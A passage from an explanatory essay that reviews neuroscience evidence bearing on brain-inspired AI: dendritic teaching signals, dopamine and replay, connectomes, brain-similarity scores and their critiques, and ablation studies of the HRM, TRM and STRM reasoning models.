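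Researchers could not test such theories properly before, because they didn't know which neurons an animal ought to change. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by setting the neurons' roles themselves. They chose eight or ten neurons in each of six mice and randomly assigned half of them to turn a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle when active. Activity in the other half turned it away. The mice had 28 seconds to reach the target and earn a drop of sugar water.

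The researchers compared the activity of each neuron's apical dendrite with that of its cell body. When the pattern was moving towards the target, the dendrites of the helpful neurons were relatively more active and those of the unhelpful neurons relatively less so. When the pattern moved away, the effect reversed. All six mice showed these opposing signals, whereas a broadcast signal would have affected both groups alike. In other mice, the researchers activated cells that inhibit the apical dendrites, which abolished the opposing signals and disrupted learning.

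This study, published in *Nature* in February 2026, is the best evidence so far that cortical neurons receive individual teaching signals. But the signals were weak. A classifier using the differences between dendrites and cell bodies just before the end of a trial could tell successful trials from failures 57% of the time, against 50% by chance. The signals also tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, whereas standard backpropagation uses the error itself. Inhibiting the dendrites could have disrupted more than the teaching signals, and the experiment didn't show where the signals come from or that they change synapses. The study's senior author, Mark Harnett, says in the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* that 50 years of research have revealed many ways to change a synapse, but not how the brain coordinates them.

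The cortex may use more than one rule to change the strength of its synapses. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) followed individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement (*Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*). Basal synapses tended to grow stronger if they were active when the neuron fired, as Hebb's theory predicts. Apical synapses grew stronger if they were active together with neighbours on the same branch. When the researchers stopped the neurons from firing, basal synapses strengthened less but apical ones were unaffected. The standard artificial neuron has no branches, so engineers might need several of them to get the same effect.

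Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, studied a more natural kind of learning. They trained mice to lick one of two spouts and then moved both spouts to the right, so that a familiar lick towards the right spout often hit the left one. On trials that called for a lick to the right, the typical rate of such errors rose from 6% to 42%. After 54% of the errors, the mouse licked again, this time towards the correct spout. Some apical dendrites were strongly active on those trials, but much less active when the mouse made the same error and gave up.

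A plain error signal should appear in both cases, so this one seems to combine the error with the correction. It peaked about 200 milliseconds after the second lick reached the spout, too late to have caused the correction but in time to help the mouse remember it. Scheib and colleagues did not test whether learning depends on this signal. Dendritic activity can also have other functions. In *Perirhinal input to auditory cortex supports memory-guided sensory perception*, dendritic responses increased once mice became experts, when an error signal should have faded.

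### Dopamine and reward-prediction error

The closest match yet between an AI algorithm and the brain involves dopamine. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons with temporal-difference learning, which Sutton had developed for machines. The neurons' firing changed in the same way as the algorithm's prediction error. At first the neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the signal and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice then did not come, their firing dropped at the moment the juice was due.

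A later idea from AI led to a more detailed prediction. In distributional reinforcement learning, a program learns the range of possible rewards as well as the average. One way to do this is to have many learners that react differently to good and bad surprises. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A learner that gives both kinds of surprise equal weight settles on an estimate of 5. If it gives good surprises four times the weight of bad ones, it settles at the value V where

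4 × (10 − V) = V

which is 8. With the weights reversed, it settles at 2. Will Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind and Harvard reported in 2020 that dopamine neurons in mice differ in just this way. A reward of a given size could excite some cells, as if it were better than expected, while inhibiting others. From these differences the researchers could roughly reconstruct the range of rewards that the mice had received.

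Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed a rival to the prediction-error account in 2022. In it, an animal that gets a reward works out which events preceded it more often than chance would predict, and dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. They gave mice sugar water at random times, and the dopamine response to each drop grew as the mice got used to the drops. In their simulations of the prediction-error account, the response did not grow. Later work from the same laboratory found that mice whose rewards came ten times further apart needed only about a tenth as many trials to learn. Standard models, in which animals learn a fixed amount per trial, don't predict this.

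The older theory has since gained some support. In 2025 Lechen Qian and colleagues gave mice extra rewards between trials. Dopamine responses to the original signal fell if the extra rewards came without warning, but not if a different signal preceded them. This contradicted Jeong's model, but a temporal-difference model could explain it if the model also represented the waiting time between trials. However, temporal-difference models can fit a lot of data if researchers can choose what the models assume the animal keeps track of. Other studies from 2025 complicate the theory without overturning it. Paul Masset and colleagues found that dopamine neurons differ in how steeply they discount later rewards. Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues found dopamine signals at the rear of the striatum that reflect how unexpected an action is, regardless of the reward it brings.

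Many dopamine neurons therefore signal something close to a reward-prediction error, at least in simple tasks, and the dispute is mostly about how the brain computes it. But Etter thinks such global signals are probably not the brain's main method of credit assignment. They could indicate to the cortex that something went better than expected, but not which of its billions of neurons should change.

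### Hippocampal replay and complementary learning systems

The hippocampus appears to solve a different problem, how to store something new without damaging what the brain already knows. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that place cells that had fired together while rats explored tended to fire together again when the rats slept. Later studies found that the cells can replay whole routes in order, many times faster than the rat ran them. Replay also occurs in waking rats, sometimes in reverse, which could help the brain learn which steps led to a reward.

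Replay is common, and it also seems to help animals learn. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues trained rats in a maze and then, while the rats rested, used electrical pulses to interrupt the bursts of hippocampal activity in which most replay occurs. These rats learned more slowly than others that received the same number of pulses slightly later, outside the bursts.

James McClelland, McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly explained in 1995 why a brain might need this arrangement. They took a network that had learned facts about animals and taught it that a penguin is a bird that swims and can't fly. When the network practised only the new facts, it lost much of what it knew about other animals. When it practised them mixed in with the old ones, it learned about penguins slowly and forgot little. Their theory of *complementary learning systems* divides the work accordingly:

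1. The hippocampus stores a new event at once, using patterns of activity that overlap little with those of other events.
2. During rest and sleep, it replays the event many times, among other memories.
3. The cortex changes a little with each replay and gradually works the event into its general knowledge.

Researchers have found a mechanism that suits the first step. In 2017 Katie Bittner and colleagues showed that one long electrical event in a mouse neuron's dendrites can turn the neuron into a place cell almost immediately, by strengthening inputs that were active up to several seconds before or after the event. Unlike Hebb's rule, this mechanism doesn't require the inputs to help make the neuron fire.

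The claim that the cortex learns slowly is more doubtful. Dorothy Tse and colleagues trained rats for weeks to find different flavours of food at different places. The rats could then learn new pairs of flavour and place in a single trial, and they still remembered them after the researchers destroyed the hippocampus two days later. McClelland replied in 2013 that his kind of network also learns quickly when new facts fit what it has already learned. That reconciles the theory with the experiment, but it makes the cortex's learning speed depend on how it organises knowledge, which the theory doesn't specify in enough detail for an engineer to copy.

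### What wiring maps add

A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first nearly complete one in 1986, for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Forty years later, nobody can derive all of the worm's behaviour from the map. An electron microscope shows where a synapse is, but usually not how strong it is or how it changes. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the neurons of living worms one at a time and measured the responses of others, covering more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The responses often differed from what the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they don't touch.

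Work on the fruit fly has been more successful. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simulation, giving every neuron the same simple electrical properties and using each neuron's appearance to estimate which chemical it releases. When they activated the model's sugar-tasting neurons, the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed also became active. About nine in ten of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming agreed with experiments.

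Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built an artificial network using part of the fly's visual wiring. They didn't know how strong the synapses were, so they used backpropagation to find strengths that let the network detect motion. The artificial neurons then responded much as their counterparts in real flies do. Both studies show that wiring can reveal a good deal about what a circuit computes, especially if researchers already know its task. The studies reveal little about learning, because the synapses in Shiu's model never change and Lappalainen's team used a training method from engineering.

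The MICrONS project's map, published in 2025, is the largest map of cortex that also includes neural activity. It covers a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, about a 500th of the brain, with more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers recorded about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. They found that neurons with similar responses connect more often than their positions alone would predict. If the whole cortex runs roughly one algorithm, this small sample might contain the whole algorithm, and some companies hope to use such data to build AI. But the map shows the synapses at only one moment. Wright and colleagues could distinguish two learning rules because they watched the same synapses change over time, which is impossible in dead tissue.

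### A microprocessor as a test

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a device that engineers already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors, from a complete map of its wiring. For its "behaviours", they used three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

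They removed the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might damage parts of a brain. For 1,560 of them, removal stopped every game from running, and for about as many it changed nothing. Removing some transistors stopped only one game. Each of these was part of a basic operation that happened to matter for that game, though a careless researcher might have concluded that a transistor was specific to *Donkey Kong*. They also found some patterns in the transistors' activity that resembled those in brain recordings. None of this revealed how the chip fetches an instruction, carries it out and moves on to the next.

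A brain usually copes much better than a chip with the loss of a single part. Neuroscientists also start with ideas about what a region might be doing, which Jonas and Kording deliberately did without. Their study is therefore a better argument against collecting data without a theory than against neuroscience as a whole. The work on dopamine succeeded because Sutton had already written down the algorithm, so Schultz and the others knew what to look for, but nobody has a comparably precise candidate algorithm for the cortex as a whole.

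Byrnes accepts much of this pessimism about biological detail. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he describes a circuit of about 30 neurons that controls a lobster's stomach. After decades of work with a full wiring map, researchers still can't fully explain how it operates. But the circuit produces a rhythm, which a programmer can do in one line of code. He argues that anything useful the cortex does must likewise have an explanation simple enough for people to find and program, however strange the underlying biology is.

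In his later series on brain-like AGI, he adds that a learning algorithm is far simpler than what it learns, so an engineer would only need to know how the cortex learns, not what it has learned. LLMs are evidence for this, since their training code is short but nobody can explain most of what their weights do.

This is a good answer to people who think that brain-like AGI must wait for a complete theory of the brain, but it doesn't show that the method is within reach. A programmer can replace the lobster's circuit because everyone already knows what a rhythm is. Byrnes gives only a general description of the cortex, as a system that learns patterns, builds a predictive model and uses the model to choose rewarding actions. Dreamer also fits that description, so the description must leave out something that sets the cortex apart. Byrnes called his belief that researchers already vaguely understand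 the cortex's algorithms a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

The following table lists a principle as disputed if it has serious rivals or rests on only one or two experiments.

| Principle | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning changes the strength of synapses | Established | Researchers have watched it happen in living animals |
| Many dopamine neurons signal something close to a reward-prediction error | Established for simple tasks | Recordings from monkeys and mice agree |
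| The brain computes that signal by temporal-difference learning | Disputed | Jeong's model explains some of the same data |
| The hippocampus replays experience, and replay helps memory | Established in rodents | Interrupting replay slows learning |
| Replay slowly trains the cortex | Disputed | The cortex can sometimes learn within days |
| Cortical neurons receive individual teaching signals | Disputed | The direct evidence comes from one task in a few mice |
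| The cortex approximates backpropagation | Disputed | Several other rules fit the evidence about as well |
| How teaching signals pass from one cortical area to another | Unknown | No experiment has followed them across areas |
| Which rules change the cortex's synapses, and how they work together | Unknown | One neuron can follow at least two |
| What overall algorithm the cortex runs | Unknown | No theory is precise enough to build from and also well tested |

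## Whether similarity scores show that networks work like brains

Researchers can compare a neural network with the brain even though nobody knows what algorithm the cortex runs. They present the same pictures or sentences to both and test whether the network's internal activity predicts the recorded brain activity. Some networks predict brain activity well although nobody trained them to. If this means that LLMs already share the brain's main principles, engineers may have less left to learn from the brain than supporters of brain-like AGI expect.

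### How to calculate a brain score

The usual method starts with recordings from many sites in the brain. A site may be an electrode or a small block of tissue in an fMRI scan, which tracks blood oxygen. For each site, a program uses some of the items to find the weighted sum of the network's units that best fits the recordings, then tests that sum on the other items.

Suppose a network has two units, and the best weights for one site are 2 and 1. The program then predicts the site's response to four new sentences:

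| New sentence | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Prediction (2 × unit 1 + unit 2) | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The correlation between the predictions and the recordings is 0.4, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even a perfect model would not reach 1, because the brain's response to the same sentence varies from one occasion to the next. Researchers therefore estimate the highest correlation that any model could reach, the *noise ceiling*, from how well repeated recordings or different people's recordings agree. If the ceiling is 0.5, the network's score is

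0.4 / 0.5 = 80%

Some researchers square both numbers first, which gives the share of the explainable variance that the network accounts for. The same network then scores 0.16 / 0.25 = 64%, so it matters which version a study reports.

### The early results

The method became popular after a study of monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the highest stage of the pathway that recognises objects. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites while monkeys saw 5,760 images of objects. They also tested thousands of convolutional networks on the same images. Networks that recognised the objects better also tended to predict the neural responses better, with a correlation of 0.78 among networks that the researchers had selected for how well they recognised objects.

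Their best network predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in the neurons' responses, nearly twice as much as earlier models. It also predicted the responses better than a hypothetical model with perfect category information, so sorting objects into the right categories can't alone explain its success.

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, applied the method to 43 language models and three sets of brain recordings from people reading or listening. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, scored close to 100% on two datasets and 32% on the third. Models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores, while skill at other language tasks made no clear difference. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language system is also built to predict.

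A network can score 100% while explaining only a small part of the variation in the brain recordings. The noise ceilings for the three datasets were 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20, compared with 0.82 for some recordings from monkeys' IT cortex. Even on the dataset with the highest ceiling, a score of 100% means a correlation of 0.32, which corresponds to about 10% of the variation. The rest is noise, or brain activity that the experiment couldn't measure reliably.

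In 2022 Ariel Goldstein and colleagues looked for more specific similarities by recording from electrodes on the brains of epilepsy patients listening to a podcast. They found signs that the brain predicts the next word before it begins, much as GPT-2 XL does, and that the brain responds more strongly to surprising words. The model's representations of words in context also predicted activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, a region important for language.

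Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, compared the order of processing in GPT-2 XL and the brain. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, and the deeper layers best matched brain activity that came later after each word. In the inferior frontal gyrus, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.85. The pattern did not appear in an area close to the early auditory cortex. This is better evidence than a single similarity score, since a network could predict the activity well and still get the order wrong. But any system that works out meaning in stages might show a similar order, whatever it does at each stage.

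### Better models, worse matches

In vision, networks have stopped matching the brain better as they improve, which suggests that progress in AI is no longer making them more brain-like. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that networks predicted the responses of IT neurons better as their accuracy on the ImageNet photographs rose to about 70%. Above that, more accurate networks predicted the responses less well. EVA-02, a 2023 network that beat people on one version of ImageNet, matched IT cortex about as well as MobileNetV3, a small 2019 network designed for phones.

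Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise an object. The most accurate networks relied increasingly on other clues, such as backgrounds and watermarks. Training networks to use the same parts as people improved their match with IT neurons. Training can therefore make a network more brain-like if it rewards that, but training for accuracy alone no longer has this effect. The most accurate networks are also slight evidence against the necessity claim, because they equalled people at one skill while becoming less like the brain.

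The trend for language is more favourable, but it also seems to level off. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with between 82 million and 70 billion weights on recordings from ten epilepsy patients. Larger models predicted brain activity better, up to about 7 billion weights. Beyond that size, predictions improved little, and one model with 66 billion weights did worse.

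In another experiment, nine people listened to stories in a scanner. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, found that models with 3 billion weights predicted the scans as well as models with up to 14 billion. They also compressed the models, by storing the weights less precisely or deleting the smallest ones. Compression made the models worse at handling syntax and how sentences fit together, yet most kinds barely changed the brain score. A model can evidently lose some skill with language without its brain score falling much.

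*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 fMRI studies, concludes that larger and more capable models generally match the brain better. It also describes a study by Lin and colleagues that accounted for larger models having more units, and therefore more numbers to fit to the recordings. When they compared each trained model with an untrained model of the same dimensions, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed. Hong and colleagues reduced all their models' representations to the same number of dimensions and still found that larger models did better, so the two results conflict.

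The largest model that Hong and colleagues tested, Llama 2, dates from 2023, so the same plateau may not apply to the systems that were proving major theorems in 2026.

### Position, word rate and untrained networks

The most serious criticism of the language results is about how researchers choose test items. Schrimpf and colleagues split sentences between the training and test sets without keeping passages together, so one sentence could be in the training set and the next in the test set. Brain signals change slowly, so recordings for neighbouring sentences are similar for reasons that have little to do with language.

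Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, tested how much this matters on the same three datasets. They built a model with no information about words, only about which items came close together in the same passage, sentence or story. It predicted the recordings about as well as GPT-2 XL, or better. When they kept whole passages or stories together, this model's score fell to zero. GPT-2 XL's score also fell but stayed above zero on all three datasets.

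With the data divided this way, the link between how well a model predicts words and how well it predicts brain activity largely disappeared. It remained only when the comparison included simple models that represent a word the same way in every context. Transformers also had no consistent advantage over recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary.

Hadidi and colleagues then asked how much of GPT-2 XL's success came from simple features. One was an item's position in its passage, sentence or story. Another was word rate, the number of words in each stretch of recording, which amounts to sentence length when every sentence stays on the screen for the same time. They calculated

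share accounted for = 1 − (V_both − V_simple) / V_LLM

where V is the variance in the recordings that each model explains. If the LLM explains 10%, the simple features explain 9% and the two together explain 10.5%, the LLM adds only 1.5 percentage points. The simple features then account for 1 − 1.5/10, or 85%, of what the LLM predicts.

Position, word rate and fixed representations of individual words accounted for over 85% of GPT-2 XL's predictions on one dataset. Position and word rate alone accounted for over 80% on the second dataset and nearly 100% on the third.

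The same features help explain a 2021 result from Schrimpf and colleagues, in which GPT-2 XL scored about 51% on average even with random weights, before any training. They suggested that the transformer's architecture might already resemble the brain's, perhaps because engineers had kept the designs that worked, somewhat as evolution does. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word rate accounted for more than 98% of what the untrained model predicted. GPT-2 receives each word's position as part of its input, so even random weights can pass that information on.

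One of the critics, Idan Blank, co-wrote the 2021 paper, and the group limits its conclusions to the three datasets. A word's position may also be a proxy for language processing. In one of the datasets, activity at many electrodes rises over the course of a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning, so a feature that tracks position will predict that activity too.

Studies with other data have found more support for the original claim. Hong and colleagues tested their models on continuous stretches of the podcast, and a trained model clearly outperformed an untrained one, fixed word representations and simple features of speech. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, by Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King, found that a model's ability to predict words was the most important influence on its brain score. But Hadidi and colleagues note that, in the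 same work, prediction ability and brain score can diverge late in training. Some of the match between LLMs and brains is therefore probably real, but the famous figure of nearly 100% is poor evidence for it.

### Controlled experiments

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues raised a broader objection in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). They argue that good predictions on a large collection of natural images can't show why a model succeeds, because so many features of these images are correlated. Psychologists normally change one feature at a time and observe the effect.

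Suppose a neuron responds only to an object's shape and a network detects only its texture. If shape and texture correlate at 0.9 across a set of photographs, the network will predict the neuron's responses with a correlation of 0.9, even though it doesn't represent shape. A picture of a cat with an elephant's skin separates the two features. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made such pictures and reported in 2019 that people usually saw a cat, while networks trained on ImageNet often classified the image as an elephant.

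Defenders of the networks reply that such failures count against a particular network and its training, not against neural networks as models of the brain. Geirhos and colleagues retrained a network on pictures with misleading textures, and it then relied mostly on shape. The improvement Linsley and colleagues got by training networks on human choices also supports this reply. But if researchers can correct each failure with new training, a high score on natural images is a poor guide to which experiments a network will fail.

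Even a network with a very good score may process information quite differently from the brain. In the brain, visual signals pass through a hierarchy of areas, from V1 to V4 and beyond, and the layers of many image networks match these areas in order. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on scans of V1 to V4. A network with a separate branch for each area predicted the activity accurately without learning a hierarchy.

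### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which could explain why networks might resemble brains despite their very different designs and training. Pictures, texts and sounds all contain information about the same world. As networks grow and take on more tasks, fewer ways of representing that world will serve all the tasks, so the networks should converge on similar representations. A brain that has to deal with the same world might converge on them too.

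To test this, Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. They listed each picture's ten nearest neighbours, the pictures that a vision model represented most similarly to it. They did the same for the captions in a language model and counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. Better language models had more neighbours in common with vision models, but the highest overlap was only about 16%, or 1.6 neighbours out of ten. This is far above chance, but also far below what a common representation would produce.

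The result also depends on the measure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that Huh and colleagues saw only a very weak trend with a standard measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that making networks deeper or wider can by itself raise similarity scores. They corrected for this by shuffling the items to estimate the scores expected by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but networks for different kinds of data still overlapped substantially in which items they placed close together.

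That narrower form of convergence seems fairly robust. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean* (2026) reports that newer, more capable language models still agree more with vision models than older, weaker ones do, provided the captions are clean and informative. But a language model and a vision model agree much less than two models trained on the same kind of data.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that correlations can't settle what a representation is about. If a pattern of activity appears for horses and also for cows on a dark night, it could represent "horse", with occasional mistakes, or "horse or cow". Two networks could also share the pattern but use it differently. To decide what the pattern represents in each network, researchers would have to look at how that network uses it.

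If the hypothesis is right, it gives little support to the case for copying the brain. Networks would resemble brains because both model the same world, so engineers could reach similar representations with a different learning method. That would weaken the claim that a brain-like method is necessary. Such a method might still reach them with less data or energy, but comparing the finished representations can't show whether it would.

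### Whether a closer match would make AI more capable

One recent experiment suggests that what makes an LLM's activity resemble the brain's overlaps with what makes it good at language. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained LLMs to predict brain activity badly while keeping them good at predicting text. On more than 200 language tasks, these models did substantially worse than matched models whose activity still resembled the brain's.

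But the experiment shows that making an LLM less like the brain harms it, which doesn't imply that making it more like the brain would help. Training that removes everything useful for predicting the brain may also remove information about meaning, which any language system needs. López-Cardona and colleagues describe an attempt to make models more like the brain, in which Meek and colleagues trained language models on brain scans or on moral reasoning. Neither kind of training consistently improved the models' performance or their match with the brain.

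If high scores mean that LLMs already share important principles with the brain, as supporters of brain-like AGI could hope, then engineers already use those principles, and the scores don't identify what is missing. If different mechanisms merely produce similar activity, the brain's mechanism is one option among several. If a score mostly reflects word position or texture, it doesn't help engineers decide what to build.

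The most accurate vision networks match IT cortex less well than weaker ones do, so a low similarity score would not support the case for brain-like AI either. The scores also measure what a network represents after training, whereas Byrnes and others want to copy how the cortex learns. To find out whether a feature of the brain makes AI more capable, researchers have to compare a system that has the feature with one that lacks it, using the same data and computing power.

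## How brain-inspired designs have performed when built

Few brain-inspired systems have been tested that way. The evidence for older methods is mostly historical, and researchers disagree about how much the successful ones owed to neuroscience. Some recent designs are easier to judge because other groups have measured what each part contributes.

### What AI has borrowed from neuroscience

*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) argues that studying the brain can suggest new algorithms and show that existing ones are worth pursuing. *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (Gershman, 2024) finds that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but that most ideas went from AI to neuroscience.

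Convolutional networks are the best example in support of Hassabis. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, whose layers imitated two kinds of cell that Hubel and Wiesel had found in the visual cortex. Simple cells respond to a line in a particular place, and complex cells respond to the same line anywhere nearby. But much of the later success came from engineering. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network of this type to read handwritten postcodes. These networks also use the same weights at every position in the image, so they can look for one pattern of 5 by 5 pixels in 576 places with 25 weights instead of 14,400. The brain has no known way of copying the strength of one synapse to hundreds of others.

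The history of experience replay is less favourable to Hassabis. DeepMind's 2015 program for Atari games stored its past moves and trained on random samples of them, which resembles the way the hippocampus replays experience. On the game *Breakout*, the program scored about 317 points with replay and 10 without it. But Long-Ji Lin had described experience replay in 1992, two years before Wilson and McNaughton published their recordings from sleeping rats. Neuroscience seems to have made DeepMind more confident in an existing method, which is useful, but not to have supplied a new one.

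Dopamine research fits Gershman's account, since Sutton formulated temporal-difference learning before anyone recognised it in the brain, although psychologists' work on animals had influenced him. The transformer drew even less on neuroscience. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* calls it "un-brain-like" because it has no internal dynamics and can't tell time. The same article says that John von Neumann's 1945 plan for the modern digital computer cited only one paper, which was about neurons. Evidently, a machine based on an idea about the brain can still be very unlike a brain.

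Etter thinks the brain at least partly inspired most breakthroughs in AI, but acknowledges a long history of failed attempts to use neuroscience. He suggests that the failures often reflect how little researchers understand about the brain. That may be true, but if successes are credited to the brain and failures are blamed on neuroscientists, no result can count against brain-inspired design. A fairer test is to remove the borrowed feature from a working system and measure whether the system performs worse.

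### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) made an unusually direct claim for a brain-inspired design. Their model (HRM), developed mainly at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, has only 27 million weights. They tested it on ARC-AGI-1, the first of Chollet's puzzle series. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

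HRM draws on three features of the brain. Higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than lower ones, different areas work at different speeds, and signals travel back and forth between them. The network therefore has a slow module, which Wang and colleagues intend for abstract planning, and a fast module for detailed computation. It works as follows:

1. The fast module updates its state several times, using the puzzle and the slow module's current state.
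2. The slow module updates its state once, using the result.
3. After a few such cycles, the network reads a proposed answer from the slow state.
4. It then starts another round from the states it has reached. There can be up to 16 rounds, and during training a learned signal can end them early.

Wang and colleagues compare the two speeds to brain rhythms, slow theta waves at 4 to 8 cycles a second and fast gamma waves at 30 to 100, but they say the modules don't correspond to particular rhythms. They defend their training method partly on biological grounds. Ordinary backpropagation would have to store every state the network passed through and trace the error back through all of them, which a brain is unlikely to do. HRM traces the error only through the last update of each module.

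HRM solved 40.3% of the puzzles in the public evaluation set. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5%, and an ordinary transformer of HRM's size, trained on the same data, scored 21.0%. But that transformer lacked both HRM's two modules and its repeated rounds, so the comparison couldn't show which of them mattered.

They also found a parallel with the mouse cortex. It concerns the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions a network's activity really uses:

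PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the amount of variation along one dimension. Two dimensions with equal variation give a ratio of 2, but if one varies nine times as much as the other, the ratio is only about 1.2. Before training, HRM's slow and fast modules both had a ratio of about 41. After training on Sudoku, the slow module's ratio was 90, about three times the fast module's 30. In the mouse cortex, the ratio for higher areas is 2.25 times that for lower areas. Wang and colleagues concede that this evidence, like a brain score, is only correlational.

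### Which parts of HRM mattered

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM on puzzles that had never been public. According to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, HRM solved 32% of them, which was impressive for such a small model. It solved 2% of the puzzles on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

The testers then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned it for the task. The two did equally well with a single round. HRM used more computation than the transformer, which may explain part of the gap.

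The repeated rounds made a much larger difference. Going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and eight rounds doubled it. Most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single round, even when both had only one round to answer.

HRM's score also depended on its training data, which included the worked examples from the test puzzles, though not the test answers. When the testers trained it on those examples alone, without the other 560 puzzles, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% with the full training set. HRM recognises each puzzle by a label and can't attempt one whose label was missing from its training. Most of its score therefore came from learning particular puzzles, whereas an LLM has to work out each puzzle from the examples in its input.

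These results are evidence against the usefulness of the hierarchy, the most distinctive feature HRM borrowed from the brain, but not against that of recurrence, the reuse of a network's output as its next input. Wang and colleagues also took recurrence from the brain, but engineers were already using it. ARC Prize points out that HRM's rounds resemble those of the Universal Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2018.

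Later studies mostly agree. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tested variants of the design at MIT and found that the fast module alone did about as well as the pair. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that recurrent transformers with a single state matched HRM on Sudoku. They also swapped internal states between puzzles to test what each module did, and the slow module was not consistently the planner. The slow state held the developing solution in Sudoku, but in mazes the fast state held the route for most of the process. Replacing the fast state with one from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points from the fourth step on, while replacing the slow state had little effect until the end.

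### A smaller model without the biology

In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montreal, published a simplified version of HRM called the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) drops the biological rationale and treats HRM's slow state as the current answer and its fast state as the working that leads to the next one. TRM keeps both states but updates them with a single two-layer network of about 7 million weights. It beat HRM on all four tests they shared, including difficult mazes, where it scored 85.3% to HRM's 74.5%.

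In experiments on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles, TRM solved 56.5% when it used HRM's training shortcut and 87.4% when it traced the error back through a full cycle of updates. The largest single gain came from dropping this shortcut, which Wang and colleagues had called more biologically plausible. Using two separate networks, as HRM does, reduced the score from 87.4% to 82.4%.

The idea of different speeds has held up better. TRM's score fell to 71.9% when it had only one state, and Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, offer an explanation. Their model, STRM, has one state, but its components change at different rates:

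new state = (1 − a) × old state + a × network output

A component with an averaging rate of a = 1 keeps only the latest output. With a = 1/49, an output still has more than half its original weight after 30 further updates. The model's answer comes only from the slower half of the components. The model solved 91.2% of the Sudoku puzzles with a range of rates, 81.9% with one shared rate and 55.0% without any averaging.

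| Test | HRM | TRM | STRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public set | 40.3% | 44.6% | 50.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2, public set | 5.0% | 7.8% | 8.3% |
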